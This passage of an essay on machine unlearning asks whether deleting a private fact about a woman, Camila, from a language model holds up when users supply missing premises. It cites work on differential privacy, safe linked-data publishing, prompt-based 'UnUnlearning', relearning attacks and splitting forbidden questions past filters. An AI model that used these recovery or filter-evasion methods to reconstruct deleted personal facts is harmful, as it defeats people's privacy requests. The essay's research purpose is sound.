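A method that fails on the short list will therefore fail on any longer list that includes it. A model that still names Wyatt's mother fails R1, whatever testers decide about stepmothers. Several methods fail as soon as a tester reverses the question, so a short list already separates good methods from bad ones. The tester can publish the forms of reasoning but withhold the questions, so that developers can't train on the test. SUITE does something similar by leaving indirect questions out of its training data.

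A pass is much weaker evidence, because it holds only for the rules on the list. RMU's score of 4 per cent was correct for direct questions but useless for predicting how it would do on reverse ones. The guarantee does not extend to side effects either. As the first table shows, deleting f is necessary with five rules on the list but is unjustified damage with three, so adding rules can make a deletion necessary that would otherwise count as damage. A tester who wants to measure damage therefore has to justify both the rules on the list and the decision to leave others off.

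So a bounded list is a reasonable basis for comparing methods but a poor one for a promise to Camila. Her neighbours will use R2 whether or not the tester included it, and they know things about her family that were never in the model.

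## What if someone brings the missing premise from outside?

Camila's neighbours know she married Xavier, because some of them were at the wedding. Suppose the operator has removed t, m, h, s and g. The model still holds f (Wyatt's father is Xavier), n (Camila's child is Nora) and i (Ivo's father is Wyatt), and t no longer follows from them. A neighbour asks the model who Wyatt's father is. It answers "Xavier", and the neighbour concludes by R2 that Wyatt is Camila's child.

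Here h (Camila's husband is Xavier) is an outside fact, supplied by the user or another source. Adding h makes t derivable, since t ∉ Ω({f, n, i}, R) but t ∈ Ω({f, n, i, h}, R). Deep unlearning requires only that t stay out of the closure of what the model retains, so the operator has fully met the definition. Similarly, someone who knows that Wyatt's sister is Nora can derive t from n, and someone who knows who Ivo's paternal grandmother is can derive it from i. All eight smallest deletion sets have this weakness, because each leaves one fact from every pair in the model.

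### Dalenius's goal

Statisticians met the same difficulty with published tables. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that useful databases can't meet this goal in general. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone hears that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint alone is of little use, but anyone who can look up the average can work out her height.

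The proof extends this to almost any secret. Suppose the secret is the number 2046, and the database publishes a figure that nobody could have predicted, such as 3817. Someone who knows both adds them digit by digit, drops the carries, and gives the attacker the result, 5853. That number fits every possible secret equally well until the attacker gets the published figure, subtracts it the same way, and finds 2046. Cryptographers call a number used like 3817 a one-time pad. The full proof also covers databases that add random noise to their answers, using error-correcting codes that let the attacker recover the same pad from slightly different figures.

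Dwork and Naor assume that the database reliably gives answers the attacker couldn't have guessed. They also assume that the data nearly always contain a secret of the relevant kind, and that the database doesn't reveal it to people without a hint. Suppose the secret is 20 bits long, and the chance that there is no secret, the chance of finding it without a hint and the imperfection of the pad are each one per cent. If the database gives exact answers, an attacker with both the database and the hint succeeds at least 97 percentage points more often than one with only the hint.

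Somebody who knows the secret has to construct the hint, and Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". The theorem shows that such hints exist, not that they are common. But it is easy to write one for a language model. Suppose a neighbour remarks that Camila's son has the same surname as the poet who wrote "They Flee from Me". A model that has lost all eight family facts can still infer that the surname is Wyatt. Deleting facts about Camila's family cannot prevent this, because the model only needs to know that Thomas Wyatt wrote the poem.

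Terry Gross doesn't need to be in the database for the hint to work, because the average would be practically the same without her. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced Dalenius's absolute goal with a relative one, differential privacy. It requires that any output be about as likely whether or not the data include a particular person's record:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here D₁ and D₂ are any two data sets that differ in at most one record, M is the randomized procedure that produces the output, S is any set of outputs, and a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. When ε is small, an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross is almost equally likely to reach any given decision whether or not the database includes her record. Harmful disclosures can still happen, but her record won't cause them.

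The formal standard for unlearning is relative in the same way, because it compares the model to a retrained one. Neither standard protects a fact that many records share. If c records change together, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(cε). With ε at 0.1, one page about Camila can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.1, but the newspaper letter and the twenty other pages that mention her son can together change it by a factor of about eight.

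### Compliance and safety

Differential privacy suits organizations that publish statistics. Others have to publish the facts themselves, often as linked data. These are triples like those in the family table, and anyone can join them to other collections on the web. Latanya Sweeney showed the danger of joining data when she disclosed confidential medical records by linking a medical database without names to a public voter list that gave postcodes, gender and ages.

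*Logical Foundations of Privacy-Preserving Publishing of Linked Data* (Cuenca Grau and Kostylev, 2016) gives a logical guarantee against such links. The longer version, *Logical Foundations of Linked Data Anonymisation* (2019), corrects some of the earlier claims and gives the example of a hospital that wants to publish three facts: Alice has seen Dr Mary, Bob has seen Dr Mary, and Mary works in oncology. The hospital doesn't want to reveal the name of anyone who has seen an oncologist, and it may replace names with blanks.

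A published data set complies with this policy if the secret doesn't follow from it. It is safe if it still complies when combined with any other data set that complies. The definition of safety covers only combinations with compliant data because nobody can hide a secret from people whose other sources already reveal it.

| What the hospital blanks out | Compliant? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | No, since Alice and Bob still saw someone in oncology | No |
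| Oncology | Yes | No, a staff list gives Mary's department |
| Alice and Bob | Yes | No, another source may list Mary's patients |
| Alice, Bob and Mary | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, there is no name to match with outside data. This protection can fail if an attacker has complete knowledge of some relation. Suppose the hospital also publishes that John's spouse is one of the blanked-out patients. Someone with a complete marriage register can look up John and learn that the patient is Alice.

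Cuenca Grau and Kostylev also show that, for a fixed policy, checking whether a data set is safe takes polynomial time if the attacker's knowledge may be incomplete. If that knowledge is complete for some relations, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Even in the easier setting, deciding whether a limited amount of blanking can make the data set safe is NP-complete.

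*Safety of Quantified ABoxes w.r.t. Singleton EL Policies* (Baader, Kriegel and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in a description logic. In its example, a boy called Ben doesn't want his new school to know that both his parents are comedians, but he has to give the school his father's name, Jerry. Ben has to hide both parents' jobs. If he hides only Jerry's, anyone who has heard of Jerry can fill it in. If he hides only his mother's, someone may know from elsewhere that she is a comedian married to Jerry.

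When the policy describes only one kind of secret, as Ben's does, Baader and colleagues prove that checking safety takes polynomial time. They also prove that there is a single best safe version, the one that loses the least information, and that it can be computed in exponential time. For policies with several secrets, they show only that checking safety is in NP. *Privacy-Preserving Ontology Publishing* (Baader, Koopmann and colleagues, 2021) describes characterizing safety for such policies as an open problem. It adds that a best version may not exist if the data come with background rules, as in the earlier example of the clan.

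The best version for Ben keeps more than his own solution does. In it, he has an unnamed mother who is a comedian and an unnamed mother whose husband is a comedian, and the logic does not imply that they are the same woman. But every reader at the school knows that Ben has only one mother and can infer that they are. The guarantee holds for outside facts but not for outside rules, so it depends on the choice of inference rules.

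### What safety would cost the family

Neither set of safety results fully covers the family's rules, but the definitions are easy to apply by hand. Complying with the policy "keep t secret" is the same as deep unlearning, while safety requires far more. Each of the facts h, f, n, s, g and i forms a support for t with one other fact that doesn't imply t on its own. Keeping any of the six is therefore unsafe, because someone could combine it with a compliant data set containing only that other fact and derive t. Since t and m have to be removed anyway, the only safe subset of the table is the empty one.

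Even facts about unrelated people can be unsafe, because the definition allows outside data to be false. Suppose the model retains the fact that Zoe's father is Zack, and neither has any connection to Camila. An outside data set could list Zack as Camila's husband and Zoe as Wyatt's sister. Then Zoe is Camila's child by R2, and so is Wyatt by R3. Under this standard, the model couldn't name anybody's father. An operator could reasonably consider only true outside facts, but that doesn't help with the family table, because everything in it is true.

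Leaving a name blank helps more. The model can safely keep "Wyatt has a father" and "Camila is married", since an outside fact can't be linked to a father or spouse who isn't named.

Baader and colleagues give an example in which adding a secret makes unsafe data safe. The same happens in the family. If only t is secret, keeping f is unsafe because somebody may know h. If Camila declares her marriage secret as well, the definition no longer considers anyone who knows h. It then counts f as safe, even though anyone can still look up the marriage in the public register.

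### Facts that nobody stated

A user joined the facts in these cases, but a model can also join them during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave each of five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then trained copies of GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between the labelled cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise in the distances. Each labelled city had about 5,000 examples, none of which gave its real name.

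When asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to work through the problem in writing. They could also use the answer to pick a typical food of the unnamed place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead, so the models had probably worked out the cities during training.

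It is hard to see how an operator could prevent this by deleting facts. One exact distance places the city on a circle around a known city. Two such circles cross at no more than two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. Almost any three known cities with exact distances would therefore form a support, together with the model's existing map of the world. The operator would have to leave distances to at most two known cities, and even two could be enough to locate the city if one of the crossing points lay in the sea.

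Treutlein and colleagues used four other tasks, with mixed results. In one, the models saw single flips of biased coins and had to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. No single flip shows the difference, and a statistician would need at least 122 flips to be 90 per cent confident. After training, 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4 could be classified correctly from the probabilities they gave to the two biases. In another task, the models had to identify an unnamed pair of mathematical functions. They did poorly, though better than chance.

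GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. This is some reason to expect later models to do better still, although the two may differ in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety, because it was unreliable and they had built special data sets to bring it out. Real training data contain many more irrelevant documents, but they are also more varied, which could help a model.

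*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models could describe behaviour that researchers had trained into them. Neither team removed a fact and then tested whether the model could infer it again, so their results don't show how often this would happen after a forget request. They do suggest that a model may infer that Wyatt is Camila's son from the rest of what it has read about the family, even if it has never read that fact.

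### Putting the fact back in the prompt

The most direct way to supply the missing premise is to put it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that users can often restore removed knowledge by describing it, because language models can learn from what they read in a conversation.

"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest facts, and theorems, which models can build from axioms. Suppose a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence and ask the model to reason about it. With the definition in the prompt, the unlearned model behaves much like the original.

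A better unlearning method wouldn't help, since even a model that had never read about tigers could follow the definition. Shumailov and colleagues have the same worry about dangerous capabilities. If a model keeps enough ordinary science to be useful, someone may be able to describe the forbidden thing in other words and let the model work out the rest. They argue this without measuring how often it works, which depends on how much of the task the user can describe and how well the model reasons.

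They also explicitly exclude privacy requests, which is right in a simple case. A user who tells the model that Wyatt is Camila's son already knows it and learns nothing when the model repeats it. But the argument does apply to Camila if the user supplies h and the model still holds f, because the model can then draw the conclusion for a user who hadn't thought of it. An assistant with a search tool might find the marriage record without the user's help.

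Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. Filters have limits, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and users can split one forbidden question into several harmless ones. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. In Camila's case, a filter that recognizes t has to contain t in some form, so the operator would have to keep a copy of the fact she wanted removed.

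### Should a request cover only what the model adds?

An operator may reply that a forget request can cover only what the model contributes. Camila's neighbours learned about her marriage at the wedding, and no company can delete their memories or predict what they know. *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015), a blog post on differential privacy, argues that organizations that run databases can reasonably be liable only for the difference that a person's participation makes. In its example, a charity's published figures harm a donor's privacy whether or not he gave that charity any money.

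The reply is reasonable as a limit on liability. Without some limit, the operator would have to delete the whole family table because of what a stranger might know.

It isn't clear how much the model contributes. The retained fact f doesn't reveal t on its own, but a neighbour who already knows h can combine the two to infer t, and without the model she might never have found f. An operator who counts only what follows from the retained facts would conclude that the model contributed nothing to her discovery, even though it gave her the only fact she was missing.

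A compromise is to list the outside facts that people are likely to have, and to require that t not follow when any one person's facts join the model's:

| Who may ask the model | What the operator must delete | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| People with no outside facts | t, m and one fact from each pair | 3 |
| People who know h | t, m, f, one of n and s, one of g and i | 3 |
| Some people who know h, others who know f | t, m, h, f, one of n and s, one of g and i | 2 |
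| Six people, each of whom knows a different one of the six paired facts | All eight | 0 |

The second row requires no more deletion than the first. It also settles whether to delete f or h, which logic left open: if the marriage is on a public register, the operator should delete f and keep h. So even a short list of outside facts can be useful. The list can also be wrong, and it is most likely to leave out facts known to relatives, colleagues and former partners, who know a lot about Camila and may be the people she wants to hide from.

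If each operator is responsible only for its own contribution, two operators can also together reveal a fact that each was asked to forget. Suppose two companies receive Camila's request. One deletes h and keeps f, and the other deletes f and keeps h. Both models satisfy the definition of deep unlearning, but a user who asks both can combine their answers to learn that Wyatt is Camila's child. Making either model safe would have prevented this, but that model would have had to lose the whole table. The companies could delete less by removing the same facts, but they would have to coordinate, because neither has a reason to prefer deleting one fact over the other.

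## Does a trained model's knowledge have a closure at all?

Every deletion set so far starts from a table of facts. Wu and colleagues had one because they trained their model on invented facts. A company that receives Camila's request has no table, only a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. To get a set K whose closure can be computed, someone has to question the model and decide, fact by fact, which probabilities are high enough to count as knowledge.

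### Testing whether a model holds a fact

Consider f, the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier. A tester could ask who Wyatt's father is and look at the probability of "Xavier", but the model may divide its probability between "Xavier", "His father is Xavier" and a polite refusal. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, avoid this by asking "Is it the case that p?" and adding up all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing. The model's confidence in p is then

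cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(p) is the total for answers that dissent.

Suppose the model assents to f with probability 0.45, dissents with probability 0.15, and evades the question the rest of the time. Its confidence is 0.75. An unlearning method then trains it to avoid questions about families, and the probabilities of assent and dissent fall to 0.03 and 0.01. The confidence is still 0.75, because the formula ignores evasions. The probability of assent is a better guide to what a user will read in one reply, but the confidence is better for judging what a persistent user might get out of the model. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the formula would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

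Models can also express doubt in words. One model might answer "Xavier" in 80 per cent of samples, while another might always answer "Xavier, I am 80 per cent sure". Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that nobody knows which of these ways a given model uses to express its uncertainty, and that changing one may not change the other.

The choice of channel can greatly change the result. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) reports a test with 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text, and the other asked whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when the tester read the probability of the first word, and by 0.122 when the model stated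 its own probability. With the first-word method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

These questions were about texts in the model's context, so the results may differ for recalled facts. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed this check almost perfectly. But if a tester takes "no" to p as acceptance of "not p", a model that answers "no" to both p and "not p" holds a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the closure would contain the target unless the operator's deletions also removed the contradiction. The family rules avoid this problem only because they never use "not".

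Irrelevant context can also change a model's answers. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence before each question and measured how far the answers shifted. For example, they put the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They drew 30 answers with and without such sentences and compared this test with three others on short factual questions, averaging over 16 models. The score below is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

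| How the tester measured confidence | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stability when neutral context is added | 0.823 | 0.166 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Agreement among paraphrased questions | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| The model's own report | 0.490 | 0.778 |

Repeated sampling ranks answers nearly as well as the first test, but its confidences are much too high because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A tester with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore put more facts in K by sampling than by adding context, even though the model is the same.

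A high threshold also protects poorly against someone who asks repeatedly. If the model names Xavier in only 5 per cent of its answers, there is still a 64 per cent chance that he appears at least once in twenty independent answers. The user then has to pick him out from the wrong names, which is easy for anyone with a short list of candidates.

### Forget sets that don't match the model

Mistakes about K cause two kinds of problem for the operator, as *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows with 20 fictitious authors. The paper uses fifteen question-answer pairs for each author, in three groups of five. The model learned the first group, and the forget request included it. The model also learned the second group, but the request left it out. The model never learned the third group, although a requester might well have asked for its removal.

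They then ran gradient ascent, or training in reverse. These are the average probabilities that the model gave to the words of the correct answers:

| Questions about | Before | After forgetting only learned facts | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested facts | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts missing from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

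In the middle column, the missing facts fell by about as much as facts about people whom nobody had asked the model to forget. General damage accounts for nearly all of that fall, so forgetting some of a person's details had almost no specific effect on the rest. In the last column, the additional items hardly improved forgetting but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the never-learned facts, which give the training nothing specific to erase, so it acts on the model's general knowledge instead. The experiment used one older model with 7 billion parameters and the crudest of the common methods, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or methods.

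This makes it hard to choose a forget set for deep unlearning. The rules may derive hundreds of facts that the model has never learned, and an operator who includes all of them to be safe could seriously damage the model. But if the operator leaves out a support that the model does hold, the model will probably retain it.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, a method called CONFS, is to query the model itself. It prompts the model with a person's name, turns the claims in the output into triples, and asks follow-up questions about the people and things mentioned. It then samples several answers to each question and drops the question if another model judges that the answers contradict it too strongly, with a cutoff of 0.7. A wrong answer stays on the list if the model repeats it consistently, because a user would still see it.

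This is a workable test for whether the model holds a fact, though the result depends on the prompts, the judging model and the cutoff. It starts from the named person and goes only one step out. From Camila it could reach h (her husband is Xavier) and, through Wyatt, perhaps f. It could easily miss g and i, the facts about Ivo's grandmother and father, which together imply the target. When used with gradient ascent, the method did less damage than the alternatives, but the probability of correct answers about retained authors still fell from 0.989 to 0.621.

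### Confidence in a chain of premises

Suppose the tester has settled on a method and finds that the model's confidence is 0.9 in h and 0.8 in f. By R2, the two together imply t, that Camila's child is Wyatt. Treating the rule as certain, t is at least as probable as "h and f". There are three common ways to score that pair:

- The weakest link takes the lowest confidence in the chain.
- The product multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the premises are independent.
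- The guaranteed minimum subtracts all the doubts from 1, so here it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2. The pair can't be less probable than this, however the premises are related.

| Score | h at 0.9 and f at 0.8 | Twenty premises at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 0.7 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the model holds both h and f. Under the weakest-link score, it also holds what follows from them, but under the other two scores it need not. The set of facts above a threshold need not be closed, because h and f can each be above it while their conjunction is below it. For a chain of twenty premises, such as a long line of managers in a company, confidence of 0.95 in each step does not guarantee any confidence in the whole chain.

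The weakest-link score, which the unlearning method DUMIC uses, is the highest probability that the premises could jointly have. For one chain it is cautious, because it treats a support as intact for longer than the other scores do. But it doesn't account for the combined effect of several weak chains that lead to the same conclusion. If each of the three pairs that imply t scores 0.5, a test with a threshold of 0.6 passes them all. If the pairs are independent and each is complete with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one is complete is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

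All three scores also assume that the confidences behave like probabilities. Qwen's first-word figures, which could reject a statement and its negation together, don't.

Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1960s, starting with Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who believes every claim that is more than 99 per cent likely believes of each ticket that it will lose. If belief is closed under logic, that person also believes that no ticket will win, despite knowing that one will. The same problem arises for a model that knows only that Wyatt's mother is one of 40 equally likely women, because it can be 97.5 per cent confident of each woman that she isn't the mother.

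David Makinson, who later co-developed the AGM theory of belief revision, described the preface paradox in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, yet they can't all be true. If a model's 99 per cent confidence in each of 700 claims is well calibrated, about seven of the claims will be wrong on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all 700 are right is less than one in a thousand.

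One response is to give up closure and keep the threshold. Another, from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, keeps closure by restricting which thresholds a person may use. On his account, a rational person's beliefs are the consequences of a single strongest belief, and the probability of that belief must stay above one half when the person learns anything compatible with it.

If h and f are independent, both are true with probability 0.72, only h with 0.18, only f with 0.08, and neither with 0.02. "Both" is stable, because its probability exceeds that of the other three possibilities combined. If it is the model's strongest belief, the threshold is 0.72 and the model holds h, f and their conjunction. The model could instead take h alone as its strongest belief, because h would still have a probability of 0.18/0.28, or 64 per cent, if the model learned that h and f weren't both true. The threshold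 is then 0.9, and the model holds h but not f. Both sets of beliefs are closed. A threshold of 0.75 isn't allowed, because the model would accept h (0.9) and f (0.8) but not their conjunction (0.72).

The drawback is that an operator can't fix the threshold in advance, because it depends on the probabilities and on how finely the possibilities are divided. With 40 equally likely mothers, no claim that excludes any one of them is stable, so the model doesn't count as believing that Camila isn't the mother. If the only question is whether Camila is the mother, "not Camila" has a probability of 97.5 per cent and is stable. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way, but for an operator it means that the closure of the model's beliefs changes with the list of questions.

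### How many of the available inferences does a model draw?

These calculations describe what follows from the model's confidences, but the model may not draw those conclusions itself. Early results were poor even for the simplest rule. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 named the mother of a celebrity, such as Tom Cruise, 79 per cent of the time, but given the mother it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. R1 treats the same reversal, from m (Wyatt's mother is Camila) to t, as automatic. A model can therefore hold m without being able to answer the question that corresponds to t.

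In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues studied inferences with two premises. They measured how often a model failed to answer a question that required combining two facts, although it could answer a question about each. The GPT-3 models failed about 40 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, directly tested whether a model that accepted that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird would also accept that blackbirds have wings. They found no clear trend among OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models of the time. Larger models did somewhat better within some families, and instruction tuning made no difference for Mistral's. The test can overstate a model's ability to make the inference, because most models' training data will have included the fact that blackbirds have wings.

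To exclude such shortcuts, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. The models combined the facts when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the 2025 version of the paper, models succeeded without writing out their reasoning if one of the two facts was real and already familiar, so the results on invented facts may exaggerate how poorly models combine facts.

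Later models do better on familiar facts. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without writing anything first, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro got about a third of the three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

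Written reasoning changes the result because the model can use each conclusion it writes as a premise for the next step, much like computing a closure round by round in the procedure for Ω(K, R). How far the model gets depends on how much it writes. It may fail to connect h and f without written reasoning, yet name Camila's child from the same weights when it has enough space. A tester who forbids written reasoning will therefore miss much of what a user can obtain.

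### Training a model towards closure

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried to bring models closer to deductive closure in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. They require a model to be coherent, meaning that the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible with one another, and complete, meaning that it also gives high probability to everything those statements imply. A model with both properties is closed under deduction.

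Deductive Closure Training starts with a seed statement, either from the model or from a trusted source. The model writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each is true. The method then looks for the most probable combination of true and false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions, and trains the model on the statements labeled true.

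Suppose the model assigns the seed, m, a probability of 0.6, then generates its reversal, t, and assigns that only 0.2. The most probable combination is that m is true and t false, at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but R1 rules that out. Of the rest, "both false" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "both true" 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The method therefore rejects m, even though the model rated it more likely true than false. If m came from a trusted source, the method would keep it and accept t as well. Closure alone doesn't determine whether to add the conclusion or drop the premise, and an operator has the same freedom when choosing a deletion set.

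In the main test, Llama-2-7B judged whether claims about various entities were true. Its accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent with no outside data. Training on the seeds alone, without implications or contradictions, reached 80.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from training the model on its own statements. The additional gain from deduction was small compared with the variation between runs. With the implications but without the consistency check, accuracy was 77.5 per cent. The method generates only one round of implications, and Akyürek and colleagues leave longer chains as an extension.

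Later work has mostly pursued the practical benefit rather than closure itself. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training notes, mostly implications of a new passage. After training on these notes, the model correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage without the passage in front of it, against 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. As the model trained on more passages, it gradually lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

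Training of this kind could work against a forget request. If an operator deletes t and m but leaves h and f, later training on implications could derive t by R2 and write it back into the weights. An operator who used the method before deleting anything might find more of the supports, because the model would state conclusions it had previously left implicit, but the model would also learn those conclusions more firmly.

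### Do logical norms apply to a model?

The weak results on inference may be irrelevant if models have no beliefs that logic applies to. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no such beliefs. A false belief is defective, but the internal states of such a model are defective only if they predict the next word badly. A false picture of the world could in principle predict it well. The training text also contains many contradictions, so it would be odd to require a faithful model of that text to be consistent.

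Hase and colleagues describe two related views of a model. In the first, it simulates the many authors of its training text, each with their own beliefs, and an edit may reach only some of them. In the second, it is more like a database, and any inconsistency is the fault of the people who built it. If the first view is right, the model might supply h in the voice of one author and f in the voice of another, without any one author believing both.

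The best reply is that after the first stage of training, developers reward models for truthful answers, among other things, so Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth can become part of the function of the models' internal states. A state with that function can be a belief, and if two such beliefs contradict each other, at least one has failed at that function. Logical norms would then apply to the chatbots people normally use, even if they don't apply to models that have had only the first stage of training.

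One weakness of this argument is that human raters reward what they think is true, not necessarily what is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Hase and colleagues add that nobody knows how far this training turns a simulator into something with a single set of beliefs. The norm the argument supports is also weaker than closure, because a model that aims at truth should avoid contradictions but gains nothing from deriving every trivial consequence of its beliefs. Hase and colleagues note that an agent with limited time shouldn't spend all of it keeping its beliefs coherent.

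A model may fail to meet a norm even when the norm applies to it. Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on statements about people and places in which some facts made others more likely. Studying at a school of architecture, for instance, raised the chance of being an architect. They then edited single facts in the model and compared its probabilities with the correct Bayesian ones. The edits spread poorly to related facts, and the model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct values.

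Camila can leave much of this debate unresolved. Hofweber and colleagues observe that someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow has no knowledge of animals. Similarly, a user who extracts h and f from the model can work out t whether or not the model believes either of them. The operator needs the closure of the facts that a user can extract. That closure is definite once someone fixes the questions, the number of samples, the threshold and the rules. Nothing in the model determines those choices, so two careful testers can get different closures from the same weights.

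### What goes when a fact goes

Forgetting may also spread through the model in ways that logic doesn't predict. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which contain private details such as addresses. They then unlearned 20 per cent of the private details and tested the model on both these and the remaining 80 per cent.

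Gradient ascent cut the model's correct answers on the unlearned details from about 14.5 to 0.49 per cent, and on details not targeted for unlearning to 0.43 per cent. Retraining the model with ten passes over 50 examples raised correct answers to about 54 per cent for both groups. After unlearning with NPO, three passes raised them to 57 or 58 per cent, whereas a model that had never seen the emails reached only 13 per cent after three passes. The unlearned model therefore still contained much of the information.

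Chen and colleagues then asked which of the untouched details were most affected. The best predictor was how similar their gradients were to those of the unlearned details. Two examples have similar gradients if training on either would change the model's weights in similar ways. Gradient similarity had a correlation with forgetting of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. The correlation for similarity in the model's internal representations was at most 0.36. A person's position in the network of who emailed whom did not predict forgetting (correlation about −0.05).

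This is good evidence that forgetting didn't follow acquaintance, but it is little evidence about implication. If Ann wrote to Ben, nothing follows about Ben's phone number, so a network of emails is a poor substitute for a set of rules. Chen and colleagues think private details differ from general knowledge, and they take it as established that forgetting general knowledge spreads along logical links. The ripple tests on edited facts don't support much confidence in that, since the edits didn't carry over to most of their logical consequences.

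Chen's result also seems to conflict with Kim's, where facts missing from the request survived. The form of the questions may explain the difference. The Enron questions all followed the template "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]", so their gradients were probably similar even for people with nothing in common. If family facts behave the same way, unlearning "Camila's child is Wyatt" could damage the model's knowledge of other people's children more than its knowledge of f, which together with h implies the target.

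The order in which a model learned its data also matters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of the same models on the same four data sets, changing only when each copy learned the data set that would later be unlearned. In nearly every case, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned that data set last. For two of the models, the effect of unlearning on math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

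In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues used 40 unsafe requests, each with two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal. They taught these answers to a 3-billion-parameter model in six orders, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. Only that wording became unlikely after four of the orders, but both wordings became less likely than the refusal after the other two. They call the second result deep forgetting, but their term covers only paraphrases. Deep unlearning also requires removing premises, which they didn't test.

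A proof for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, supports the experiments. Two linear models that learn the same data in different orders end up with slightly different weights. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the part of this difference that the forget set affects, so the models' predictions move apart exponentially. At most one can stay close to a model retrained without the forgotten data. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. A method that also trains on retained data might avoid the problem, but it would take more computation.

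In some of the language model experiments, two copies gave almost identical probabilities on both the forget set and the retained data before unlearning began, but diverged within a few steps of unlearning. An operator could therefore know the model's confidence in every fact about Camila's family and still be unable to predict which of those facts the model would lose along with t.

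## Can current methods remove a fact together with its premises?

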